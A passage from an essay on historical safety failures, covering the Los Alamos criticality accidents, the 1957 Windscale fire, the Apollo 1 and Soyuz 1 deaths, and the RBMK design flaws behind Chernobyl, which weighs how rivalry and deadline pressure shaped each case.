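The scientists themselves faced another familiar danger. To design a bomb, they had to know how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, and they measured this partly by hand. They stacked material around a ball of plutonium, one piece at a time, to reflect neutrons back into it while instruments counted the neutrons. If they added too much, the reaction would grow out of control and release a burst of radiation.

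On the night of 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core. The only other person in the room was a guard. His counters showed that the next brick would be too much, and as he pulled it back, it slipped from his hand onto the core. He died less than four weeks later. Los Alamos set up a committee to review such experiments and required at least two people, two neutron monitors and a written plan that covered emergencies.

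These rules addressed the accident that had just happened. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same core in front of seven people. He was lowering half of a hollow beryllium ball over the plutonium. The safe method left spacers in place so that the gap could never close completely, but Slotin removed them and held the gap open with a screwdriver, as he had done many times. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The rule against working alone had, if anything, exposed more people. Los Alamos then stopped hand assembly and had operators run the experiments by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

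Slotin's habit is an example of what Vaughan would later call normalization of deviance, since each successful demonstration made the screwdriver look safer. Neither death can be blamed on a race against a rival. Germany had been out of the war for more than three months when Daghlian died, and all fighting had been over for nine months by the time of Slotin's accident. Blaming the lack of a rival would also go too far, because the hand methods dated from the wartime rush, many experienced people had left, and two accidents are too few to show a trend. Still, the laboratory had time to replace those methods once the war ended, and it gave them up only after the second death.

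## The Windscale reactor fire, 1957

Britain had sent scientists to help build the bomb at Los Alamos, but in 1946 the US Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with allies. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. To make the plutonium, the Ministry of Supply built two reactors, then known as piles, at Windscale (now called Sellafield) on the northwest coast of England. It started them up in 1950 and 1951. In 1954 Parliament handed the country's nuclear work to a new state corporation, the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority.

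The Authority had no competitor at home and no foreign race to win, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955. But it did have a deadline. In March 1955 Prime Minister Winston Churchill publicly committed Britain to building a hydrogen bomb on a tight schedule. The United States and the Soviet Union then began to discuss a test ban, which might have taken effect in 1958, before Britain had a bomb to test. The government also wanted to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, and a working bomb would help its case. For the managers at Windscale, a test ban was much like the threat of cancellation in the earlier calculation, since a long enough delay could make the work worthless.

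The Authority had little financial reason to look for dangers. Batten (2011), in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, cites a minister who told the House of Lords in 1956 that the Authority got almost all its money from Parliament and, like the government, did not insure its plants. An insurer would have had a reason to ask what might go wrong. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the piles, had said in 1953 that it was "absolutely essential" to know more about the safety of reactors.

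### Energy stored in graphite

Each pile was a stack of about 2,000 tons of graphite with 3,440 horizontal fuel channels. Each channel held a row of 21 uranium rods in aluminum cans. When uranium splits, it releases fast neutrons, and the graphite slows them so that they can split more uranium or turn it into plutonium.

As they pass through the graphite, the neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place. A displaced atom holds extra energy, like a compressed spring. In fairly cool graphite, most of these atoms stay where they are, and the energy builds up for months. If the graphite gets warm enough, some of them drop back into place and give off heat, which warms the surrounding graphite and frees more atoms to do the same. Physicists call the stored energy Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, who discovered the effect during the Manhattan Project.

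Operators could release the stored energy by annealing the graphite. They shut the reactor down, turned off the cooling air and restarted it at low power until the graphite was warm enough to start releasing its energy. Then they shut the reactor down again and let the release spread through the core by itself. Every release was different, and some pockets of graphite kept their energy.

The cooling system made overheating especially dangerous. Fans blew air through the channels and then directly out of a chimney more than 400 feet tall. The British engineers had rejected the water cooling used by the Americans, partly for safety. Water absorbs neutrons, so if a reactor of that kind lost its water, the chain reaction would speed up as the core overheated. Air cooling could also be set up sooner, and Hinton estimated that it would cut costs by 40%. But hot uranium burns in air. If a can split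 and the uranium caught fire, the fans would feed the fire and carry smoke up the chimney, while turning them off would let the core get hotter.

### Cockcroft's filters

In 1947, Terence Price, a new recruit at the program's research laboratory at Harwell, worked out the consequences of such a fire. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the head of the design committee told him, "Don't be so silly lad," because two tons of air went up the chimney every second and nobody could filter that much. Price's worry still reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, who came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. Builders had already put up the first 70 feet of one chimney, so the filters, which Hinton's office called "Cockcroft's follies," had to go at the top.

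Cockcroft was partly lucky in calling for the filters. He did so after learning of uranium dust near a reactor at Oak Ridge, but the dust later turned out to have come from a chemical plant. After the piles had run for a while without incident, Hinton proposed removing the filters because pushing air through them cost about £3,000 a week. Gethin Davey, the general manager at Windscale, objected, and the works committee sided with him. Britain had no nuclear inspectorate to require filters, so they stayed only because people inside the program defended them.

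### More output from the same machine

In 1950, calculations showed that the first pile would have trouble sustaining a chain reaction. Aluminum absorbs neutrons, so in August and September a team under Tom Tuohy trimmed a sixteenth of an inch off each of the roughly one million aluminum cooling fins on the fuel cans. The pile started up in October.

In May 1952 the second pile heated up while it was shut down. The first did the same in September, and smoke came out of the core. The smoke was from charred fan oil, but investigators concluded that Wigner energy had caused the heating in both piles. Closing them would have delayed the weapons program by up to four years, so the operators began regular anneals instead. Scientists from Harwell attended the first two or three, then left the operators to run the rest on their own.

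Annealing took a pile out of production, and managers gradually doubled the energy it could generate between anneals. Meanwhile, the releases became harder to achieve and needed higher temperatures. The assistant manager, J. L. Phillips, asked for enough thermocouples, or electrical thermometers, to show temperatures throughout the core. He got 66 for the graphite, about one for every 52 fuel channels, and 20 for the uranium.

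The hydrogen bomb program needed tritium, which a reactor can make by irradiating lithium. There was no time to build a new reactor, so the operators loaded the existing piles with cartridges of lithium-magnesium, an alloy that burns easily. One early design had a rod 0.65 inches across inside two aluminum cans, with a layer of lead between the cans. Engineers feared that the lead would melt, and in December 1956 they switched to a one-inch rod in a single can. The new design removed the danger from the lead, but it held more than twice as much alloy behind a thinner barrier.

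The piles were already leaking before the fire. In 1955 surveyors found particles of uranium oxide around the site. Thirteen spent fuel cans had missed the water channel that should have caught them and had slowly oxidized in the air duct. Some of the filters were also faulty. By July 1957 radioactive strontium in local milk had reached two-thirds of the acceptable level for infants.

### The fire

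The first pile was due for its ninth anneal in October 1957, after running longer than it had before any previous anneal. The operators shut it down early on Monday 7 October and began heating it that evening. By the next morning most of the thermocouples showed the graphite cooling, as if the release had died out too soon. The physicist on duty, Ian Robertson, decided to heat it again.

Operators had done this before, but under stricter conditions. In 1954 and 1955 they waited 24 hours, until every thermocouple showed a falling temperature. In 1956 they went ahead when all but one did, and in 1957 when only most did, which looks like a small case of normalization of deviance. Robertson's only formal written guidance was a memo of less than a hundred words, according to David Mosey, a nuclear safety specialist cited by Nuclear Engineering International.

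The second heating began at 11 a.m. on Tuesday. Through Wednesday the graphite stayed at around 350°C, which was normal for an anneal, but the temperature in one channel climbed to 405°C. This looked like a late release of Wigner energy, and the operators let in air several times to cool it. The other temperatures fell, but that one did not. The thermocouples were placed for normal running, so they could miss the hottest places during an anneal.

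Early on Thursday afternoon, instruments in the chimney detected radioactivity. The operators assumed that a can had burst, as others had before. Their detector for locating burst cans did not work at such high temperatures, so they turned on fans to cool the core. At about 4:30 p.m. they opened a plug at the front of the pile and saw glowing metal. The fire may have been burning for nearly two days, and the cooling air had been feeding it.

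Davey had flu, and Tuohy, now his deputy, was at home looking after his family, who also had it. Tuohy came in and climbed to the top of the pile to look down at the flames. About 120 channels were alight. Men tried to push the burning cans out with steel rods and then with scaffolding poles, which came back red hot. They also emptied the surrounding channels to make a firebreak. Before dawn on Friday they pumped in carbon dioxide, with no obvious effect.

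Water was the only option left. Hot metal can strip the oxygen from water and leave hydrogen, which might explode, and replacing air with water might have restarted the chain reaction. Waiting was dangerous too, because graphite much hotter than 1,200°C might release a further store of Wigner energy and set the whole pile alight. At 8:55 a.m. the crew turned on the hoses, gently at first. Nothing exploded, but the fire kept burning. It began to die only after 10:10, when Tuohy shut off the fans that had been keeping the heat bearable for the firefighters. In an interview quoted by Lowry (2017), he recalled going up several times to check, standing to one side "sort of hopefully" to avoid the radiation. The crew kept the water running for thirty hours.

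### The fallout

The pile's instruments gave little information about what had escaped, so scientists have estimated the release from weather records and ground contamination. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, found that the plume had gone further east than earlier studies assumed, so they raised the estimates. They think their figures for the main radioactive substances are accurate to within a factor of about two. Their figure for iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, is 1,800 terabecquerels, about a thousandth of what Chernobyl released. The filters caught much of the dust but could not stop gases.

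BBC News' *Windscale fallout underestimated* (2007) reported that the new figures implied about 240 cases of cancer, up from about 200. Such totals come from multiplying a tiny risk by a very large number of people, and nobody can identify the individual cases. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, studied people born near the plant between 1950 and 1958, the group most likely to show an effect. Of 4,709 people born in the more contaminated parts of Cumbria, five developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county.

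With so few cases, a small increase cannot be ruled out, but the risk is unlikely to have been more than one and a half times normal. This does not refute the estimate of 240, most of which concerns other places and other cancers, but McNally and colleagues consider such predictions unreliable. They also give credit to a quick ban on local milk, which led to about three million litres being poured away.

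### Penney's report

On 15 October the Authority appointed its own committee of inquiry, with the approval of Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister. The committee had already reported when a member of Parliament asked for an independent investigation two weeks later. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, lists the members. The chairman, Sir William Penney, ran the bomb design program and was therefore the customer for Windscale's plutonium. The others were the deputy director of Harwell and two of the Authority's engineering consultants.

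Penney's board of inquiry was frank for a group of insiders. In ten days it interviewed 37 people and concluded that the second heating had come "too soon and too rapidly". The heating had most likely split a uranium can, though the board could not rule out that a lithium-magnesium cartridge had failed instead. The board praised the firefighters but strongly criticized the Authority's equipment and organization, and it called for clearer responsibility for safety. Penney said "It was both" when an interviewer asked him, in a Reuters (1957) film, whether man or gear had failed.

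The Authority wanted to publish the whole report. Macmillan admired its "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness" but refused. Richard Wakeford, one of the scientists who reassessed the release, explains in IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* that Macmillan feared the failings the report described would endanger talks on nuclear cooperation with the United States. Cooperation resumed the following year.

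On 8 November 1957 Macmillan gave Parliament what he called a "less technical version" of the report on the fire (Hansard). His introduction blamed inadequate instruments and errors of judgment by unnamed staff. On the same day, Britain carried out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, over the Pacific. The full report stayed secret until 1988. Macmillan kept it even from Hinton, who by then headed the electricity board that would run Britain's nuclear power stations. The monopoly was more willing to admit its failings than the government was, and the government's secrecy made it harder for the electricity board to learn from them.

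The fire led to an outside regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which began work around 1960. This was a real change, but the 1959 licensing law exempted the Authority's own sites. The inspectorate also had to recruit its experts from an industry that the Authority dominated. Ronald Gausden, who had managed the piles at the time of the fire, joined in 1960 and became chief inspector in 1976. He knew better than most people how a reactor accident happens, but he came from the organization whose habits most needed outside scrutiny.

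### How much did the deadline matter?

Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, thought the government had unfairly blamed the operators for an accident that "had become inevitable". One reason was that the British knew too little about graphite. American secrecy had cut them off from most of the wartime research, and nobody at Windscale could tell how much Wigner energy remained in each part of the core. But in 1948 Edward Teller had warned scientists at Harwell that a release of this energy might set fire to a fuel rod. The British scientists judged the risk slight compared with the dangers of water cooling. Eight anneals then passed without a fire, which seemed to support their judgment.

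A shortage of skilled people probably made matters worse. Engineers were reluctant to move to such a remote site, and the operators had to carry out a poorly understood procedure without Harwell's scientists beside them. More staff might have produced better instructions, but another physicist on the night would have had readings from the same 66 thermocouples.

Production pressure in the wider sense explains more than the hydrogen bomb deadline does. The deadline cannot explain the unexpected heating in 1952, which came more than two years before Churchill's announcement. And if a uranium can failed first, as Penney thought likely, the fire could have started even in a pile that made only plutonium. The wider pressure kept the piles running after 1952, stretched the time between anneals and left no time for a long shutdown in which engineers could have studied the graphite and fitted more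 instruments. Hinton had expected the piles to last about five years, or ten at most, and the first was seven years old when it burned. Soon after the fire, the Authority decided that the undamaged second pile was too unsafe to run and closed it, though in 1952 closure had seemed too damaging to the bomb program.

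## Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1: accidents during the race to the Moon

The American and Soviet Moon programs of the 1960s offer a comparison for programs that ran without a rival, because they had a competitor as well as the kind of deadline pressure that managers faced at Windscale. In 1961 President Kennedy set NASA the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended, and in 1964 the Soviet government secretly approved a landing of its own. In early 1967, less than three months apart, each program lost a crew in a new spacecraft.

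### A fire in pure oxygen

On 27 January 1967, astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were in an Apollo capsule on top of an unfueled rocket in Florida. They were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, planned for 21 February.

In space, the cabin would hold pure oxygen at about 5 pounds per square inch, because a single gas needed lighter and simpler equipment than a mixture. The engineers could not use such a low pressure on the ground, because the capsule's walls were built to withstand higher pressure inside than outside. They filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly more than the pressure outside. Oxygen accounts for only about 3 of the 14.7 pounds of pressure in ordinary air, so the cabin held more than five times the normal amount. It also contained plenty of nylon netting, foam pads and Velcro, which burn fiercely in such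 a gas.

The inner hatch opened inward so that cabin pressure would help seal it in space. When the fire heated the gas, the rising pressure held the hatch shut. The cabin burst about fifteen seconds after the crew first reported a fire, and the men soon lost consciousness and died from the toxic fumes.

According to NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire thought an electrical arc near the floor had probably started it, but could not identify the source for certain. The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". No fire or medical team was standing by, and nobody had written a procedure for a fire inside the capsule. Neither NASA nor its contractor had recognized beforehand that the test was dangerous, according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968).

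The board also found many signs of hurry. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the capsule before carrying out 113 significant engineering orders, and engineers issued 623 more afterwards. The test team received a 209-page revision of its procedures the evening before the fire. Managers were supposed to complete and sign a list of problems to settle before the test, but they agreed orally to go ahead without it.

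In August 1966 the crew complained about the flammable material in the cabin. The spacecraft's program manager ordered its removal, but much of it was still there in January. The best-known earlier warning is a review of North American led by Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, who sent his findings to the company's president in December 1965. NASA had ordered the review because of the contractor's "continual failure" to make enough progress, so Phillips was partly pressing the company to catch up. After the fire, the review looked like a prediction that NASA had ignored, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes it as having little direct bearing on the fire. The review did prove that NASA had not kept Congress, its sponsor, fully informed, and even the agency's head, James Webb, was apparently unaware of it.

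The race to the Moon explains NASA's haste better than it explains the use of pure oxygen in the Apollo 1 capsule. NASA had filled its capsules with pure oxygen on the launch pad throughout its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini. No fire had broken out, and the practice came to look safe. A program without a competitor could have developed the same habit.

### Three failed rehearsals

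The Soviet Union planned to regain its lead with Soyuz, a new spacecraft. Two ships would dock in orbit, and two cosmonauts would crawl from one to the other. Vasily Mishin took over the design bureau responsible for Soyuz after the bureau's founder, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966.

NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, by the historian Asif Siddiqi, describes the three uncrewed tests that preceded Soyuz 1. In November 1966, the first ship lost most of its maneuvering fuel within fifteen minutes of reaching orbit. It came down on the wrong path, and an explosive charge destroyed it to keep it from landing outside Soviet territory. In December, the next rocket shut down at ignition. About 27 minutes later, with workers back at the pad, the escape system fired by itself and set the rocket on fire, killing one man. The third ship, in February 1967, landed on the frozen Aral Sea with a hole burned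 through its base, a failure that would have killed a crew.

Many officials concluded that a pilot could have saved the first ship by taking over the controls, so they saw its failure as a reason to put a crew aboard rather than run another uncrewed test, the natural next step. Mishin asked each organization to judge whether its own system was ready, and most recommended a crewed flight. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head at the bureau, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, most of his colleagues were confident in it. At least two other senior officials objected at different stages, and majorities at various meetings overruled them.

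On 14 April, nine days before the launch, technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of training the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the flight, but that there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch". He had been confident before all the earlier flights. By then, anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to make the case for stopping it, and general unease was not enough.

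Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. One of the ship's two solar panels failed to open, and some of the equipment for pointing the ship also failed. Mission control canceled the second launch. Komarov then manually lined up the ship for its return, using a procedure that no cosmonaut had practiced. The small braking parachute came out but could not pull the main parachute from its container. The reserve parachute tangled with the braking one, and the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometers per hour.

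The official inquiry concluded that the difference in pressure between the cabin and the thin air outside had squeezed the container and jammed the parachute. The February flight could not have revealed this, because the hole in that ship's base had let the pressure equalize. Engineers later circulated another explanation, that factory workers had baked the ship's heat-resistant coating with the parachute container uncovered, which left the container's inner walls rough and sticky. Siddiqi prefers this version in his book, but The Space Review reports that some of the factory's workers denied it. If either explanation is right, the three men due to fly on Soyuz 2 would almost certainly have died too.

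### Anniversaries and the Americans

Before Soyuz 1, no cosmonaut had flown for two years, during which NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. The Soviet leadership also wanted a success in time for political occasions. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* lists the May Day holiday and a summit of communist leaders in Czechoslovakia, where the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could have boasted about it. The fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution followed in November.

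These dates would have fallen in 1967 even without an American program, and a government can demand a triumph for a holiday when it has no competitor. But because of Gemini, another uncrewed test would not have counted as a triumph. Siddiqi also suspects that many leading designers feared for their jobs. Mishin complained in 1990 that his superiors had constantly rushed the work, though he denied that this had led his deputies to approve systems they doubted.

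The Apollo 1 fire eased the pressure on the Soviet program, since outside analysts expected Apollo to lose at least a year, but it also gave the Soviets a chance to catch up. In early March, less than seven weeks before Komarov died aboard Soyuz 1, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that his program was in less of a hurry than the Americans had been.

### The list of 203 faults

Many popular accounts add that inspectors found 203 faults in Soyuz 1 and that nobody dared to pass the list to Brezhnev. IFLScience's *The Final Words of Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* traces the number to *Starman*, a 1998 biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. According to the book, Gagarin, who was Komarov's backup, examined the ship with senior technicians, and a ten-page memo reached the KGB officer Venyamin Russayev but went no higher.

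The story depends on Russayev, and nobody has confirmed it. In Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, the space historian Robert Pearlman points out that nobody had heard of Russayev before. Siddiqi rejects several related claims, including a tearful video call between Komarov and the Soviet premier. He does not address the memo there, but his detailed account of the flight has no list of 203 faults.

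The evidence for the number is therefore weak, although the Soyuz certainly had many known faults. Besides the 101 anomalies reported in April, engineers had found 2,123 defects in the first flight model in 1966. They had expected to check the ship in thirty days but needed four months to fix it. Two of seven parachute drop tests that year failed.

The claim that officials sent Komarov to a death everyone foresaw has much weaker support. Mishin's notes show that Komarov himself pressed for crewed flights as soon as possible, and Mishin's deputy heard Gagarin express the same impatience. Even the officials who objected to the launch never suggested the parachute would fail.

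### Stopping while the race went on

NASA delayed crewed flights to make the Apollo capsule safer after the fire, which shows that a race does not always override safety. It flew no crew until Apollo 7 on 11 October 1968, more than twenty months later. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outward in seconds. They removed or replaced much of the flammable material and burned full-size mock-ups of the cabin to test the changes. They also began filling the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. Congress created a safety advisory panel, though it had no power to stop a launch.

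Most members of the review board worked for NASA, and Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* records that many reporters expected a cover-up. But the board was as frank as Penney's inquiry into Windscale had been, and this time the government published the report. Because three men had died in a program the public was watching closely, and Congress held hearings, NASA could hardly have gone on as before, whatever the Soviets were doing.

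The delay also set NASA back less against the Soviets than it could have expected. The Soviets grounded their cosmonauts after Komarov's death while they redesigned the parachute container and flew more uncrewed tests. Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz 3* (2018) notes that both countries were ready to resume only in October 1968. But NASA had stopped in January, three months before it could have known that its rival would stop too. Both programs were much more willing to delay flights once crew members had died.

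The race did more lasting harm by keeping the two sides from learning from each other. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership* recounts that after Komarov's death, Webb asked whether cooperation could have saved the lives already lost. He did not know that a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had burned to death in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, an accident the Soviet Union kept secret for more than twenty years. News of it would have been one more warning, though it might not have saved the Apollo crew, since American researchers had already had fires in oxygen chambers.

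### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

Despite its new caution, NASA took a very large risk the following year. It had planned to follow Apollo 7 with an Earth-orbit test of the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, but by the summer of 1968 the module was running late. In August George Low, who managed the spacecraft program, proposed sending Apollo 8 into orbit around the Moon without it, which left about four months to prepare.

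Before Apollo 8, the Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, both times without a crew. On the second flight, it shook badly, two engines shut down early, and another failed to restart. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so its crew would have to rely on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit and would have no second craft to shelter in. An oxygen tank explosion like the one on Apollo 13 in 1970, which that crew survived by using their lunar module, would have killed the Apollo 8 crew.

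The managers who approved the plan gave opinions about its risk without estimating the odds. Apollo Explorer describes an August meeting at which Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's center in Houston, called it the "minimum risk of all Apollo plans". He had just said that it improved the chance of meeting the goal, so he seems to have been considering the risk of failing to reach the Moon as well as the danger to the crew. In November the president of North American's space division admitted that going into lunar orbit was riskier, but said that repeating Apollo 7 would be "a risk with no gain". A General Electric executive warned that a less ambitious flight would hurt morale.

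The odds quoted today come from later recollections. Chris Kraft, the head of flight operations, is said to have told the wife of Frank Borman, the mission's commander, that her husband had a fifty-fifty chance of coming home. Bill Anders, another of the three astronauts, remembered putting his own chance of not returning at about one in three. Neither figure came from a calculation, and Kraft may have been speaking loosely, but they suggest that people close to the flight thought it far more dangerous than Gilruth's phrase implies.

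Historians disagree about how much the Soviets mattered to the decision. Borman recalled hearing that his mission had changed because the CIA expected a Soviet flight around the Moon before the end of the year. Smithsonian magazine's *To Boldly Go* adds that the CIA was regularly briefing Webb on such plans. But The Space Review found no mention of them in NASA's official records of the decision or in Low's diary. Low said he was worried that the program would miss Kennedy's deadline. The lack of any mention proves little, because the intelligence was secret and Low had his assistant destroy at least one memo. Most likely, the change was attractive because the lunar module was late, and the Soviet flights made it urgent. In September, after Low's proposal, the uncrewed Soviet ship Zond 5 flew around the Moon and returned to Earth.

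NASA did keep the option to call off or shorten the Apollo 8 mission. Webb withheld final approval until Apollo 7 had flown, and Thomas Paine, who succeeded him as acting head, gave it only on 11 November. According to a NASA document published by American Spacecraft, controllers could keep the crew in Earth orbit if something looked wrong, or have them loop around the Moon and return directly. Mishin's bureau, by contrast, had attempted a docking and a spacewalk on the first crewed flight of a ship that had never completed a successful test. Apollo 8 entered lunar orbit on 24 December and returned safely, though one success cannot show that the odds were good.

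### NASA after the race

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket had exploded on its launch pad less than three weeks earlier, and Soviet officials soon turned to space stations and denied that they had ever been racing. In 1975 the two countries docked an Apollo and a Soyuz in orbit in a joint mission.

NASA's share of federal spending kept falling after it won the race to the Moon. It dropped from a peak of about 4.4% in 1966 to about 2.3% in 1969 and 1% by 1975. In 1970 NASA canceled three planned Moon landings, and President Nixon announced that space would have to compete with other national priorities. Congress had always approved NASA's budget one year at a time, but during the race NASA could argue that a cut might let the Soviet Union reach the Moon first. Afterwards it had to justify its funding in other ways, and it promised that its next vehicle,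 the Space Shuttle, would fly often and cheaply.

NASA can be compared with and without a rival, but the comparison is imperfect. Its budget began to shrink three years before the landing, while the race was still on, and many experienced engineers left as the work ran out. If NASA became less careful in the shuttle years, the loss of money and people may have contributed as much as the loss of a competitor.

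## Soviet nuclear power before Chernobyl

Soviet nuclear power was much closer to an uncontested program than either Moon program was. State bodies designed, built, ran and inspected every reactor in the country, and no rival could take over their work. On 26 April 1986, the unit 4 reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Two design faults made the explosion possible. The reactor's designers had known about one for a decade and the other for more than two years.

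### Who answered for the reactors

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building made the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. It had its own factories and closed cities, and it also controlled the institutes that developed power reactors. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow was responsible for the physics, and a design institute called NIKIET drew up the plans.

A 1966 government decree put a different body, the Ministry of Power, in charge of running the new plants. Wellerstein (2017), reviewing a history of the industry by Sonja Schmid, describes two groups with very different habits: the secretive physicists and engineers of the weapons complex, and the planners and operators of the electricity supply. The operators had enormous responsibility, but the state did not trust them with every detail of how the reactors worked, because some details were military secrets.

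This division left nobody responsible for the safety of a plant as a whole. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the Soviet nuclear regulator, led a commission on the accident, and the IAEA published the commission's 1991 findings alongside the agency's own. The commission found that plant staff could make no important decision without the designers' approval, yet the designers were not responsible for the outcome.

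Safety oversight of Soviet nuclear plants was weak. Three bodies approved the safety report for Chernobyl's unit 4 in 1975, and one of them was a division of the weapons ministry whose institutes had designed the reactor. The government set up a state committee for nuclear safety only about three years before the accident. According to Steinberg's commission, even this committee was not an independent safety authority, because it was part of the same state authorities that built the plants and sold the electricity.

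### A rival design at home

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a stack of graphite 7 meters high and nearly 12 meters across, with about 1,660 vertical channels for fuel. Water flowed up each channel and boiled, and the steam drove turbines. The RBMK's designers had a competitor inside the Soviet Union, which also built the VVER, a reactor that kept its fuel and water in a single steel vessel under high pressure, as most Western reactors do.

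In 1967 planners drew up three versions of the Chernobyl station, one each with RBMKs, VVERs and gas-cooled reactors. The RBMK version came out worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries approved the gas-cooled version in 1968 but switched to the RBMK nine months later because its equipment was easier to get. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that Soviet factories could not mass-produce the VVER's steel vessels. The government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Wellerstein adds that an RBMK could also make plutonium for weapons if necessary, and that leaving out a containment dome kept costs down.

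Competition between the VVER and RBMK designs did little for safety. Two Soviet ministries chose between them largely according to what the factories could deliver, and both types went into production. By April 1986, 15 RBMKs were in operation. In an open market, the makers of the VVER might have won customers by pointing out the RBMK's flaws. But other countries also chose reactors for reasons that had little to do with safety. According to Johnston's review of Schmid's *Producing Power*, the American preference for water-cooled reactors owed much to the Navy's early funding of submarine engines.

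### Why steam made the reactor speed up

When the reactivity of a chain reaction is zero, the power is steady. Positive reactivity makes the power rise, and negative reactivity makes it fall. Operators can handle a small positive reactivity because some of the neutrons, a small fraction called beta, appear seconds after the rest and slow any change. Once reactivity exceeds beta, the power can multiply within a fraction of a second, too fast for any operator or control rod.

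Losing the cooling water in an RBMK would speed up the chain reaction, a weakness that had helped to put British engineers off water cooling for the Windscale piles. Boiling had the same effect, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, and the faster reaction made more heat and more steam. In most Western power reactors, the chain reaction depends on the water to slow the neutrons, so it dies down if the water boils away.

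In an RBMK, the effect of steam on reactivity depended on the age of the fuel. A new reactor contained more than 200 extra absorbers, and steam slightly reduced its reactivity. As the fuel aged, operators replaced the absorbers with more fuel to get more energy from the core. In the reactor's normal working state, losing all its water would have raised reactivity by four to five times beta, the fraction of fission neutrons that are delayed. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise to only about twice beta and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down.

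From 1973 onwards, measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, contradicted the design figures. Engineers raised the proportion of uranium-235 in the fuel from 1.8% to 2% and added an automatic system to steady the power. Malko reports in *The Chernobyl Reactor* that by the end of the 1970s experiments had shown that a proper fix would require 2.4% uranium-235 and about 80 absorbers left permanently in the core. These changes would have made the electricity more expensive, and nobody made them until after the accident.

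### Rods that could add power

An RBMK had 211 control rods to regulate the reactor and stop it in an emergency. Most of them entered the core from above. The upper part of a typical rod was boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons. Below it hung a 4.5-meter graphite section, which kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the absorber. The water would otherwise have absorbed neutrons needed for the chain reaction.

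The graphite section of each control rod was shorter than the core, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 meters of water above and below the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so for the first few seconds the rod increased the reactivity in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, compared with two to four seconds in other types of reactor.

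An early draft of the design, from 1965, had been safer. Its absorbers were 7 meters long and covered the whole height of the core, and 68 of its rods were for emergencies. The final version cut most of the absorbers to 5 meters and reserved only about 20 rods for emergencies.

The operating reactivity margin measured how much absorber was still in the core, expressed as a number of control rods. The operating rules required a margin of at least 26 rods in normal running, the chief engineer's permission to go lower, and an immediate shutdown at 15. A low margin strengthened the effect of steam and left many rods at the top, where they would add reactivity on their way down. But the rules treated the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread, and the operators understood it that way.

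Calculations after the accident show how much the emergency system depended on the reactivity margin, measured in control rods. With a margin of 30 rods, pressing the emergency button cut reactivity strongly. At 15 rods, the cut over the first six seconds was less than beta, the delayed neutron fraction. At seven, the rods added reactivity for the first eight seconds. Yet the control desk had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 meters away calculated it every 10 to 15 minutes, and low margins did not trigger an alarm or automatic shutdown.

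### The warnings

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel broke in unit 1 of the Leningrad station and radioactive material escaped. Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, two Ukrainian historians, call this the largest accident before Chernobyl and a precursor to it. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. But in May 1976 a commission of the weapons ministry concluded that the steam effect was still an unsolved problem and that the RBMK could not shut down fast enough to counter it. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster emergency system.

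According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, Chornobyl NPP's own account, the station's staff knew practically nothing about the 1975 Leningrad accident. They could have learned from it, because the Leningrad operators had also let their operating reactivity margin fall well below the equivalent of 15 control rods before the accident.

In 1982 a fuel channel ruptured in Chernobyl's unit 1. The IAEA considers this and the Leningrad accident signs of major weaknesses in the design and operation of RBMKs, but the accidents led to only very limited changes. A 1980 NIKIET study had already listed a falling margin, aging fuel and low power among the conditions that could make an RBMK less stable.

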